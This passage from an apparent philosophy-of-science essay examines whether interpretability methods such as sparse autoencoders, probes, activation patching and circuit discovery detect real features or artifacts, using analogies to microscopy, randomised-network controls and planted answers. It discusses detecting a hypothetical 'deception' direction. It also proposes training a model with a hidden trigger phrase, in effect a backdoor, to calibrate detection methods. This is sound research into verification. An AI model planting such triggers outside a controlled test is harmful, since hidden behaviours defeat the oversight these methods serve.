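Bogen and Woodward use Hacking's case to show that investigators can test an instrument without a theory that explains how it works. They simplify the history a little by defending observations made before Abbe with checks that Hacking describes for much later instruments. Their general point still holds, because a biologist can carry out those checks without knowing any optics. Hacking says that one needs theory to make a microscope but not to use it.

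Bogen and Woodward's own example is a neuroanatomist tracing a nerve cell in a slice of stained tissue. She has to pick the cell out from a tangle of other things visible at the same focus, follow its connections as she changes the focus, and perhaps record it all in a drawing. Without slicing, staining and mounting she would see nothing, but these steps also leave marks that look like parts of nerve cells. If she suspects that a branch comes from the stain, she can try a different stain, look for the branch in unstained tissue, or manipulate it and see whether it behaves as expected. She doesn't need to understand the chemistry of staining in detail, but she does need some idea of how stains go wrong, because a second stain helps only if it doesn't leave the same marks for the same reason.

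Hacking says that we see with a microscope when its image is a good map of the interactions between the specimen and the light, electrons or sound that the instrument uses. Bogen and Woodward prefer to distinguish seeing from detecting. They object to the philosopher Dudley Shapere's definition, on which scientists observe whatever transmits information directly to a suitable receptor. Hacking accepts this definition if the processing does not depend on the theory under test. By Shapere's definition, Davis's team observed neutrinos from the sun, but they also observed the tank of cleaning fluid, the argon and the flashes on the screen, because these transmit information too. The definition therefore can't separate phenomena from data. It also wouldn't help a physicist who wanted to know whether neutral currents exist, since the answer depended on the number of stray neutrons and not on how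 closely detecting resembles seeing.

The dispute over the word "seeing" does little to weaken Hacking's position, because he admits that using the word does not show that the thing seen is real. He and Bogen and Woodward disagree more substantially about phenomena. Hacking thinks that phenomena rarely occur in nature and that physicists make most of the ones they study. Bogen and Woodward reply that this describes data much better than phenomena.

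### Van Fraassen's refusal

None of this persuades the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), he holds that science aims at theories that are right about whatever people could observe without instruments, and that a scientist may accept a theory while staying agnostic about the rest. He counts Jupiter's moons as observable because we could in principle go there and look, but not blood platelets, which are too small to see without a microscope at any distance.

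The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* reports two objections that van Fraassen made to Hacking in 1985. First, Hacking claims to know that the tiny disc is a grid because people made it that way, but whether they succeeded is the point in dispute. Second, the argument from coincidence assumes that persistent agreement between instruments must have a true explanation, which van Fraassen denies.

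In his 2001 paper, van Fraassen suggests that we think of a microscope as a device that creates new things to look at, instead of a window onto things too small to see. He compares its images to rainbows. Everyone can see a rainbow and a camera can record it, always at an angle of 42 degrees, but two people standing apart will locate it in different places, so there is no coloured arch at any of those places. Van Fraassen admits that microscope images differ from rainbows because we can consistently treat them as pictures of real objects, but he denies that we have to. When a tree is reflected in a lake, we can also look at the tree itself and measure how tree, reflection and observer line up. When we view a paramecium, a single-celled organism, through a microscope, we can only assume that a similar relation holds.

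Marc Alspector-Kelly replied in 2004 that the same doubt would affect ordinary sight, since there too we assume a relation between the tree, our experience of it and the place where we stand. William Seager, in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls van Fraassen's answer to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", and that seems fair. A biologist who follows van Fraassen need not believe in dense bodies, but she still has to ask, as Skaer did, whether the dots came from the platelet or from the electron microscope, because she needs to know whether they will turn up when she changes the technique. Comparing the two microscopes gives her evidence about that, whatever she believes about things too small to see.

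Bogen and Woodward thought their distinction gave them a separate argument against van Fraassen. If theories only have to be right about what people can observe, they said, then a theory of lead has to fit the scattered thermometer readings, and no sensible scientist would ask that of it. Apel shows that van Fraassen can answer this argument. Inferring the melting point from the readings requires observable samples of lead, statistics and some assumptions about error, but no unobservable objects. Van Fraassen already allows inferences from what people have observed to what they could observe. The melting point is observable in the way that dinosaurs are, because someone would see it under the right conditions, without disturbing factors. Van Fraassen can therefore accept the melting point as a phenomenon and stay agnostic about neutral currents.

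Apel concludes that the distinction between data and phenomena helps neither side in this dispute, which seems right. Applied to a neural network, the distinction also suggests that van Fraassen could accept a pattern in a direction's activations, because anyone can print the numbers, and stay agnostic about whether the network represents deception.

### The mesosome

From the mid-1950s, electron microscopists reported a bag-shaped membrane structure inside certain bacteria and named it the mesosome. Many microbiologists thought it had a part in cell division, but it does not exist in living bacteria. In *Defending Robustness* (1994), Sylvia Culp summarises Nicolas Rasmussen's 1993 account, in which microscopists treated images of bacteria prepared by a variety of techniques as evidence for mesosomes for 15 years before deciding that the preparation had produced them. According to *Two artists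 combine art science and skepticism*, a magazine article, the cause was chemical fixation, the treatment that preserves cells for the microscope. Researchers realised in the late 1970s that mesosomes did not appear in unfixed cells. Microscopists had been able to reproduce the result repeatedly even though the structure was a product of the preparation.

Rasmussen took this as a failed test for robustness, the principle that a result is probably real if different techniques agree on it. He argued that the microscopists had not used the principle and would not have been justified in using it. He also thought that rival microbiologists applied the same general rules in incompatible ways, and that these differences could decide the controversy. Culp answered that a fuller reading of the research papers shows that the more robust body of data eventually went against the mesosome, and that microscopists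 used robustness to reject it and were right to do so. In 1999 Robert Hudson disagreed with her and doubted that robustness matters much. He argued that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they asked whether a given way of preparing cells was reliable and believed or rejected its pictures accordingly.

Culp and Hudson may be closer than this suggests. Counting the techniques that show mesosomes proves little until one knows which of them could go wrong in the same way. If all the preparations included chemical fixation, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. To judge whether techniques are independent, a researcher needs some idea of how each can fail, which is a good part of what Hudson describes. Hudson's microbiologists also needed a reason to think a process reliable, and one of the best reasons is that its results match those of a process with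 different faults.

The dense bodies hold up better under this scrutiny. The electron microscope shows them without any stain, while the fluorescence microscope needs one, so no single staining fault could explain both images. Looking at a metal grid would never have exposed the mesosome as an artifact, because a grid needs no fixing and so tests the lenses but not the preparation of the specimen.

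So it matters whether the methods' likely errors have different causes. Apel's example from astronomy illustrates this. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found that the speed of the star 51 Pegasi towards or away from us changes in a regular cycle, and they inferred that a planet was pulling on it. The star could also have been pulsating, or turning with spots on its surface. Measuring its speed a thousand more times would not have distinguished between these explanations, since all three would produce a cycle. Astronomers can also look for a planet by measuring a star's position or brightness, which yields quite different data.

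### Exact readings and shared faults in neural networks

A researcher who studies a neural network can record and patch activations exactly, advantages that no microscopist has. She can also make her own version of the metal grid by setting the weights of a small network by hand so that one attention head detects repeated names. She then knows what a good method ought to find there and can check whether hers does. Van Fraassen's objection to the metal grid has little force here, because she can print out every weight and, given enough time, do the arithmetic on paper.

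These advantages mostly correspond to better lenses, whereas the mesosome was an artifact of how the samples were prepared. In interpretability, choosing the texts, layer and method is like preparing the sample. Testing a method on a hand-built network may not reveal a bad choice, because the builder probably gave the network the kind of structure the method looks for.

Suppose that direction 4,012, which might respond to courtroom vocabulary instead of lying, came from a sparse autoencoder. The researcher then trains a probe on the same activations to separate texts that contain lies from texts that do not, and the probe's direction is almost identical to 4,012. This agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between Skaer's two sets of pictures, because both methods started from the same activations. If courtroom vocabulary separates the two groups of texts, both methods will find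 it.

Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Before any test, the researcher thinks it equally likely that direction 4,012 represents deception and that it does not. Each method will support "deception" nine times in ten if the label is right and twice in ten if it is wrong. After one favourable result, the probability that the label is right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

If a second method has errors of its own, unconnected with those of the first, another favourable result raises the probability to

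0.9² / (0.9² + 0.2²) = 0.81 / 0.85 = 0.95

Now suppose that the second method uses the same texts, so that whenever the first is wrong the second repeats the mistake nine times in ten. The probability becomes

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.81 / 0.99 = 0.82

The second result adds no evidence, but a researcher who treated the methods as independent would believe it had cut her chance of error from 18% to 5%.

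Patching is more like the microscopist's needle, and it can show something that neither the autoencoder nor the probe could. If changing direction 4,012 changes what the network writes, the network uses something in that direction. This is much weaker evidence that direction 4,012 is exactly the right one. For small changes, the effect of pushing the activations along a direction is roughly proportional to cos φ, where φ is the angle between that direction and the one to which the output is most sensitive. A direction 45 degrees away still has 71% of the full effect. In a space of 768 dimensions, a direction chosen at random would typically have about 4%, so a large effect rules out a chance match. It doesn't rule out a nearby direction, and a direction for courtroom talk might well be close to one for lying.

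The checks open to the researcher differ in how much they share with the autoencoder that suggested the label:

| Second check | Shared with the autoencoder | Could it expose the courtroom mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on the same activations | Texts, layer, search for directions | No |
| A probe trained and tested on lies told outside courtrooms | Layer, search for directions | Yes |
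| Patching direction 4,012 | Layer, the direction itself | Only if the output she measures separates lying from legal talk |
| New prompts, with no use of the activations | Only the label | Yes, if "deception" and "courtroom" predict different answers |

The last check resembles the role Hacking gives biochemistry. Biologists believe in the structures they see partly because chemists can identify them by their chemical properties, without relying on the microscope image. Researchers can likewise observe a network's answers to new prompts without using an autoencoder. These answers can't show where in the network a feature is, but a label that predicts them correctly has passed a test it could have failed.

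The same question applies to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, which tests its groups of prompts by comparing the circuits found for each. The strength of this evidence depends on how the groups were formed. If the same estimates of which components matter produced both the groups and the circuits, some difference between the circuits would follow automatically. Ablating each circuit on prompts not used to form the groups would be a more independent test, because it could show that the grouping is useless.

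The hardest shared fault to notice is an assumption built into every method at hand, as fixation was for the mesosome. Autoencoders, most probes and much feature patching assume that a network represents each thing by a direction. Suppose a network instead represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. A probe for Tuesday would find the direction that points at Tuesday. On that direction, Tuesday would score 1, Monday and Wednesday about 0.62 (the cosine of a seventh of a turn), and the other days less. With a cut-off of 0.8, the probe would never make a mistake. An autoencoder could find the same direction, and patching it could change the network's answer to Tuesday. All three methods would correctly show that the network distinguishes Tuesday from the other days. But the researcher would probably report seven separate features, and she would discover the circle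 only if she did something different, such as plotting the average activations for all seven days together.

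## Could the method have failed to find what it found?

The people counting flashes in Pettersson's Vienna laboratory kept reporting protons when a shield covered the supposed source. Their counts were not evidence that elements like carbon emit protons, because they would have reported protons whether or not these elements emitted any, though this did not prove that carbon emits none. The rival laboratory in Cambridge also found that even trained observers could not reliably tell the flashes of protons from those of the alpha particles that both laboratories fired at their samples. Bogen and Woodward point out that nobody needed a theory of vision to see that the counters were unreliable.

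Bogen and Woodward argued that critics of telepathy research can reject its data without knowing what went wrong in any particular experiment. Similarly, if a method produces its usual findings on a neural network with nothing in it to find, a researcher can reject those findings as evidence without knowing what produced them.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can make an equivalent of the shielded source by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first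 layer) and randomised the rest. A third used the models' weights from before training. The control was the trained model, given new random numbers for every token, so that a repeated word had a different representation each time.

They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these and scored the resulting directions automatically. A language model described each direction from the texts that activated it. The researchers then marked tokens in other texts, and the language model used the description to judge which of the marked tokens really activated the direction. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The usual measures of reconstruction gave broadly similar results.

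The score does differ between trained and randomised models in some settings. Randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, though the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models got larger. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Heap and colleagues suggest a reason why random networks might do so well. Suppose that the input to a layer is already a sum of a few directions, x = Dz. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

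Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z stay the same. If one entry of z was large only for French words, an autoencoder can still find a direction active on French words, because the text contained them. Real layers also include steps that are not simple multiplications, but in small experiments the outputs of random networks looked at least as sparse as their inputs. Heap and colleagues do not claim to know how much each effect contributes.

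On this explanation, the direction for French words is not a mistake. It tracks something real in the text, and it becomes an artifact only when the researcher credits the network with having learned it. To look for that difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

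H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A direction that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if directions there represented more abstract things. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. High entropy alone proves little, since the control with random inputs had it too, but the randomised models mostly failed to produce directions with both high entropy and an accurate description.

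### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many small volumes of brain tissue without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some that seemed to respond. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, 10,000 tests on pure noise will give about 500 positive results.

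The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it looks for correlations between the network's activations and whether a review is positive, and finds many that pass the usual threshold. A standard correction would remove these. It would not help with a probe that does much better than guessing on a random network, because that result is not a fluke of many tests. The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many re-randomised copies of the network and calculate

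p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network. If none of 100 copies does, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, it is 0.31. Even 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper tries this test on three probes. The first predicts sentiment from BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. It did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer, although the margin over them grew in later layers. A random network probably preserves enough information about which words a review contains to predict sentiment, since words like "terrible" are strong evidence of it. The second probe predicts parts of speech, and it passed only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in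 the token embeddings and random layers preserve it.

The third probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and in the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The claim that the network's layers add to its information about place therefore passed a test that the sentiment probe failed. The gain was small compared with what the embeddings already contained, though training had also produced the embeddings.

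Methods that intervene on a network have the same problem. The paper cites work in which researchers obtained circuits and other causal explanations from random networks.

### Random directions in a trained network

One can also leave the network unchanged and randomise part of the autoencoder. The encoder sets how strongly each direction is active, and the decoder contains the directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one of these components at random values and trained only the other. Their main experiments used the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 directions.

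They compared these baselines with ordinary autoencoders on several standard scores. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. For probing, they picked the single direction that best separated, say, positive from negative reviews, and measured its accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. For editing, they swapped the strengths of selected directions between "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The first row is for one common autoencoder design, and the other rows are for another.

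| Score | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Probing hardly distinguishes learned directions from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of directions, some will line up with any given concept by chance, which is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. The random versions do clearly worse on the other two scores.

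The paper's main claim, that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, relies largely on a third baseline. Its directions start at random and can move during training, as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This baseline scored 0.79 on reconstruction, against 0.85 for the fully trained autoencoder, and up to 0.78 on editing. The descriptions of its directions were about as accurate as those for the trained autoencoder, at 0.88 against 0.90.

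But this baseline can learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6t, where t is any direction at right angles to r. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target unrelated to r. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of the activation lists here, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline's success is therefore weaker evidence against autoencoders than the word "random" suggests. It does show that high scores don't determine the directions very closely, since quite different directions score about as well.

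### Planting the answer

A control with nothing to find can show that a method gives false positives. Calibration checks whether the method finds something when it is there, by trying it on a case with a known answer. Davis did this when he released a counted number of argon atoms into his tank. To calibrate autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They then trained four current designs of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active directions.

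In the easier version, every planted direction was active equally often. Three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine above 0.8 with anything in its dictionary. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it allows exactly the same number of active directions for every input, which leaves less room for other solutions.

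In the more realistic version, some directions were active in about 6% of the samples and others in a few per million. All four designs now reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This could matter a great deal in practice, because a researcher looking for deception is probably looking for something rare.

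An autoencoder can reproduce the data well from the wrong directions. In a space of only 100 dimensions, there are so many ways to combine 20 directions out of 3,200 that a sum of wrong ones can come close to the right total. A researcher therefore can't tell from the reconstruction score, which training optimizes, whether she has found the planted features.

Heap and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a similar test, in which autoencoders recovered the planted directions almost perfectly, provided that the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. Korznikov and colleagues planted 32 features per dimension, and they note that earlier tests typically planted only about two. A calibration is informative about problems of similar difficulty, but nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how often each is active.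 Davis was better placed because he calibrated with the same tank, fluid and kind of atom that he used in the experiment.

Both tests also favored the method, because the planted data were sums of a few directions, as autoencoders assume. That makes its failure hard to excuse. Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovery would be harder on more realistic data, in which features tend to occur together. This is plausible but needs testing.

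### A patch that works for the wrong reason

One way patching can go wrong is clear in a small network with known wiring. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace a component's activation along only one direction. They found that such a patch can change the output exactly as if it had changed a feature, while working through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. They concluded that a successful patch needs further evidence, not that patching is unfit for interpretability.

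Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, go through the example in detail. The network has an input x, three hidden units and one output:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3 = x

The model copies its input through H3. H1 also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. H2 would strongly affect the output, but it is always zero.

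Suppose the researcher runs the network on 1, which gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and patches in activations from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). If she patches H3, the values become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as it should be. If she instead patches along the diagonal between H1 and H2, the output is also 5. The two runs differ along this diagonal only because H1 differs, and the patch makes up the difference by raising H1 and H2 by 2 each. The values become (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch gives the right output without changing H3, the only unit the network uses in an ordinary run. It takes its information from H1 and changes the output through H2, which does nothing in an ordinary run.

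Nobody would choose this diagonal by hand, but a computer search might find it. In distributed alignment search, which Wu and several of his co-authors developed, the researcher trains a direction until patching along it has the effect she predicted. The search accepts any direction that has this effect, including one like this diagonal. Similar freedom would have ruined Millikan's experiment if he had let his unit of charge be as small as he liked.

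To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into the part that the next set of weights maps to zero and the remainder, then patch with the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect an illusion. Wu and colleagues reply that this check would also reject H3. The remainder of H3's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The same calculation for the diagonal gives 2.6, or 40%, so the check counts more strongly against the genuine direction than against the false one. Wu and colleagues also say that the original implementation made matters worse by rescaling both parts to length 1. In this network, however, rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, so the check passes both and still doesn't distinguish the genuine one from the false one.

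Wu and colleagues conclude that these effects are facts about the geometry of networks, not illusions. Their argument is good against this particular check, but the original worry remains. After the diagonal patch, H2 and H3 have the values 2 and 1, a combination that no input produces. After the H3 patch, they have the values 0 and 5, as in an ordinary run on 5. We can therefore tell the two cases apart by comparing the patched and ordinary values of the units that feed the output. This assumes that individual units are the right things to compare. Wu and colleagues would dispute that, since they stress that linear algebra has no preferred set of axes and that networks often represent things across many units.

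Wu and colleagues also question whether Makelov and colleagues found the effect in a real language model. The experiment used GPT-2 and sentences like the one about Mary and John, and searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first. In the MLP layers, patching along the trained direction produced the predicted answer in between 0% and 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues routinely got about 85% in their own work on another model, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, the average fall in the gap between the two names' logits, which can be large even when the answer rarely changes.

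If Wu and colleagues are right, the search is more reliable than the toy network suggests, because it was free to choose any direction and still found almost nothing. But it could fail only by the stricter measure. If a researcher counts a shrinking gap as success, the method is much less likely to fail.

### A circuit with two routes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses another tiny network with a known mechanism, this time to check a test for circuits. The input X is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. A alone passes this test perfectly, and so does B alone, so a researcher who prefers the smallest circuit that passes will report only half of the mechanism.

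She can expose the mistake with a different intervention, setting A to 1 while X is 0. The real network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the circuit with only A, and only the circuit with both units predicts every result correctly. The usual test could have rejected a circuit with neither unit, but not one missing only A or only B. Whether a method could have failed therefore depends on the kind of mistake.

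### What would settle the question for one method

Schindler's worry that scientists use the theory under test to judge their own data applies fairly well to the standard scores for autoencoders. A researcher who assumes that activations are sums of a few directions trains a dictionary to produce such sums, then treats their accuracy as a sign that she has found the network's features. But three out of four autoencoder designs had respectable reconstruction scores while missing over 90% of the features present, and feature descriptions stayed accurate even in large untrained networks.

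Woodward replies that a theory may help produce its own evidence as long as the evidence can still count against it. The controls support him, because they exposed these failures without relying on any view of what networks represent. Whatever features turn out to be, a network with random weights has not learned any, and researchers who plant a direction know where it is. The place probe and the TopK autoencoder show that a method can also do well on such tests, at least in some conditions.

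To test whether a method could have failed, a researcher could first choose the score, then run the complete procedure on the trained network and on copies with random weights, using the same inputs. If she searches for the best direction in the trained network, she has to search for it in the copies too. If the copies score as well, the score can't support a claim about what the network learned.

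If the trained network does better, she still needs a planted answer, preferably in a network as large as the one she cares about. She could train a language model to answer differently whenever a rare phrase appears, then give colleagues who don't know the phrase both this model and a copy without the training. The method passes if it finds the phrase in the first model and nothing in the second. If it reports a hidden phrase in both, it is no better than the Vienna counters. Some planted answers should also fall outside the method's assumptions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, because a method that passes only on single directions may report directions whatever the network's actual structure.

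## Do circuits stay the same when the measurement changes?

A method for finding circuits can recover planted answers and find nothing in random networks, yet still produce a different circuit when researchers change the prompts or the way they patch. By Bogen and Woodward's rule, that would suggest an artifact. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names is the best case to examine, because it is probably the most studied circuit in any language model.

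### The name-choosing circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the network completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the network preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two names' logits was 3.56. They proposed that the network finds the names in the sentence, rules out any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

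To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output, patching in activations from sentences with three unrelated names and letting each patch affect only chosen later components. Three late heads raised the gap most. These "name movers" attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to. Four earlier heads steer the name movers away from "John", using information from heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, one of which works against the right answer.

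Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activations of every head outside it with their averages on the three-name sentences. The gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network and compared the resulting gaps. The two gaps were mostly similar when the heads were random or formed a whole group. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the two gaps differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original gap. The circuit evidently left out some of the ways the network chooses the name.

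They also tested the proposed algorithm without patching anything. If the network relies on repetition, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. They inserted a sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the network ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not itself the problem. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. Still, the prediction could have failed.

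### Changing the patch and the score

The choice of corruption matters even when two methods are meant to remove the same information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, 2023) compared swapping words in the prompt with adding random noise to the numbers that represent a word. Adding noise to the second "John" cut the probability of the right name from 0.481 to 0.129. But noise, like zeroing, can put the network in a state that no real sentence produces.

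The output measure can exaggerate or hide an effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide, recommends logits because effects on them are mostly additive, whereas probabilities change fastest near a threshold. If only two names compete, the same patch effect, adding 2 to the logit gap in favor of "Mary", raises the probability of "Mary" from 27% to 73% when the gap starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it starts at 4.

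The guide also warns that patching clean activations into a corrupted run is not the reverse of patching corrupted activations into a clean one. The first tests whether a head is sufficient, and the second tests whether it is necessary. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Restoring one in the corrupted run brings back the answer, so it looks crucial, but corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. If the network needs both heads, the results are reversed. The patching formula gives a number for both experiments.

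Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the test behind the figure of 87%. When they ablated individual connections between components (edges) instead of whole heads, the score was much higher, with a median well over 100%. The score tended to fall when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they compared had used the same combination of choices.

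Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the whole network has gaps of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 0.5. If we average the gaps first, the circuit recovers 3.5/4.1, or 85%. If we calculate the percentages first, we get 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that such extremes come mostly from dividing by a gap near zero, as in the second prompt, and not from a circuit that behaves very differently from the network. This part of the instability is a fault in the score, and researchers can remove it by reporting the difference itself.

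The choice of ablation is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers whose mechanisms were known because a compiler had set their weights. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". It has a connection that carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing the connection's activations with those from another text changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activations to zero removes the position information and breaks the calculation. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit implied by zeroing, even though the methods replaced activations with those from other texts, and the methods seemed to fail. All three scored perfectly when tested against the circuit implied by replacement.

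Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a circuit requires specifying the ablation as well as the prompts. For the name task, replacing activations with zeros also tests whatever makes the network output a name at all, while replacing them with their average over sentences about people leaves that in place. This need not conflict with Bogen and Woodward's distinction. In the compiled network, one known mechanism explains both results, which measure different things. Disagreement between ablations counts against a circuit only if no single mechanism can explain it.

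### Changing the prompts

Testing every edge in a large network by patching is slow, so automatic methods usually estimate each edge's effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. They average the estimates over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the resulting circuits vary. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. With a common gradient estimate, it was often larger than the mean.

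They then changed the prompts and repeated the whole procedure. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no shared edge. These are averages over three tasks and three models:

| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and network disagree |
|---|---|---|
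| Redrawing at random from the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| Using a new set of prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, redrawing from the same prompts changes circuits more than writing new prompts does. This may be because a redrawn set repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third of the originals. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under redrawing is above 0.8, and on average these circuits fall well short.

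Changing the settings of the method had a greater effect. In a small Llama model, on a task where the answer must be a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only 3, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the network on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was obviously better. On the name task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, from circuits of 6 and 9 edges that shared one. This is much weaker evidence about how good circuits vary, because both circuits disagreed with the network on 69% of the prompts.

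Part of the variation comes from the estimates. The usual method, a version of integrated gradients, changes the corrupted prompt into the clean one in small steps, averages the output's sensitivity to an activation over those steps, and multiplies the average by the activation's total change. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, when the sensitivity is 5, then rises to 4 in the second, when the sensitivity is 1. The usual method gives 4 × (5 + 1)/2 = 12. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead multiply each sensitivity by the change in that step, which gives 5 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4. Their circuits overlapped across samples of prompts at least as much as the usual method's, and often more. Better estimates therefore gave more consistent circuits, as Woodward would expect if there is a phenomenon to detect.

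But better estimates did not remove the differences between templates. In the same 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by template, overlapping a good deal within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits for the name task also depend on the prompt. According to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), GPT-2 small's circuits depend strongly on whether the giver or the receiver comes first, while Pythia's depend more on the wording.

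This result may be compatible with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, despite the apparent contradiction. A circuit averaged over many templates can be stable because the mixture of templates is stable, even if the network never uses that circuit for any one prompt. Similarly, the mean of the invented patching effects of 0.93 and 0.33 was 0.63 however often anyone repeated the experiment, though neither effect was 0.63.

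Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of templates is unlimited. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but it can't be evidence that circuits are stable, because under this definition no task could have two circuits. To test stability, researchers would need to define the group from some prompts and test it on others. Training networks to use few connections didn't solve the problem either. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these networks, but the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks increased by a similar amount.

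### Self-repair

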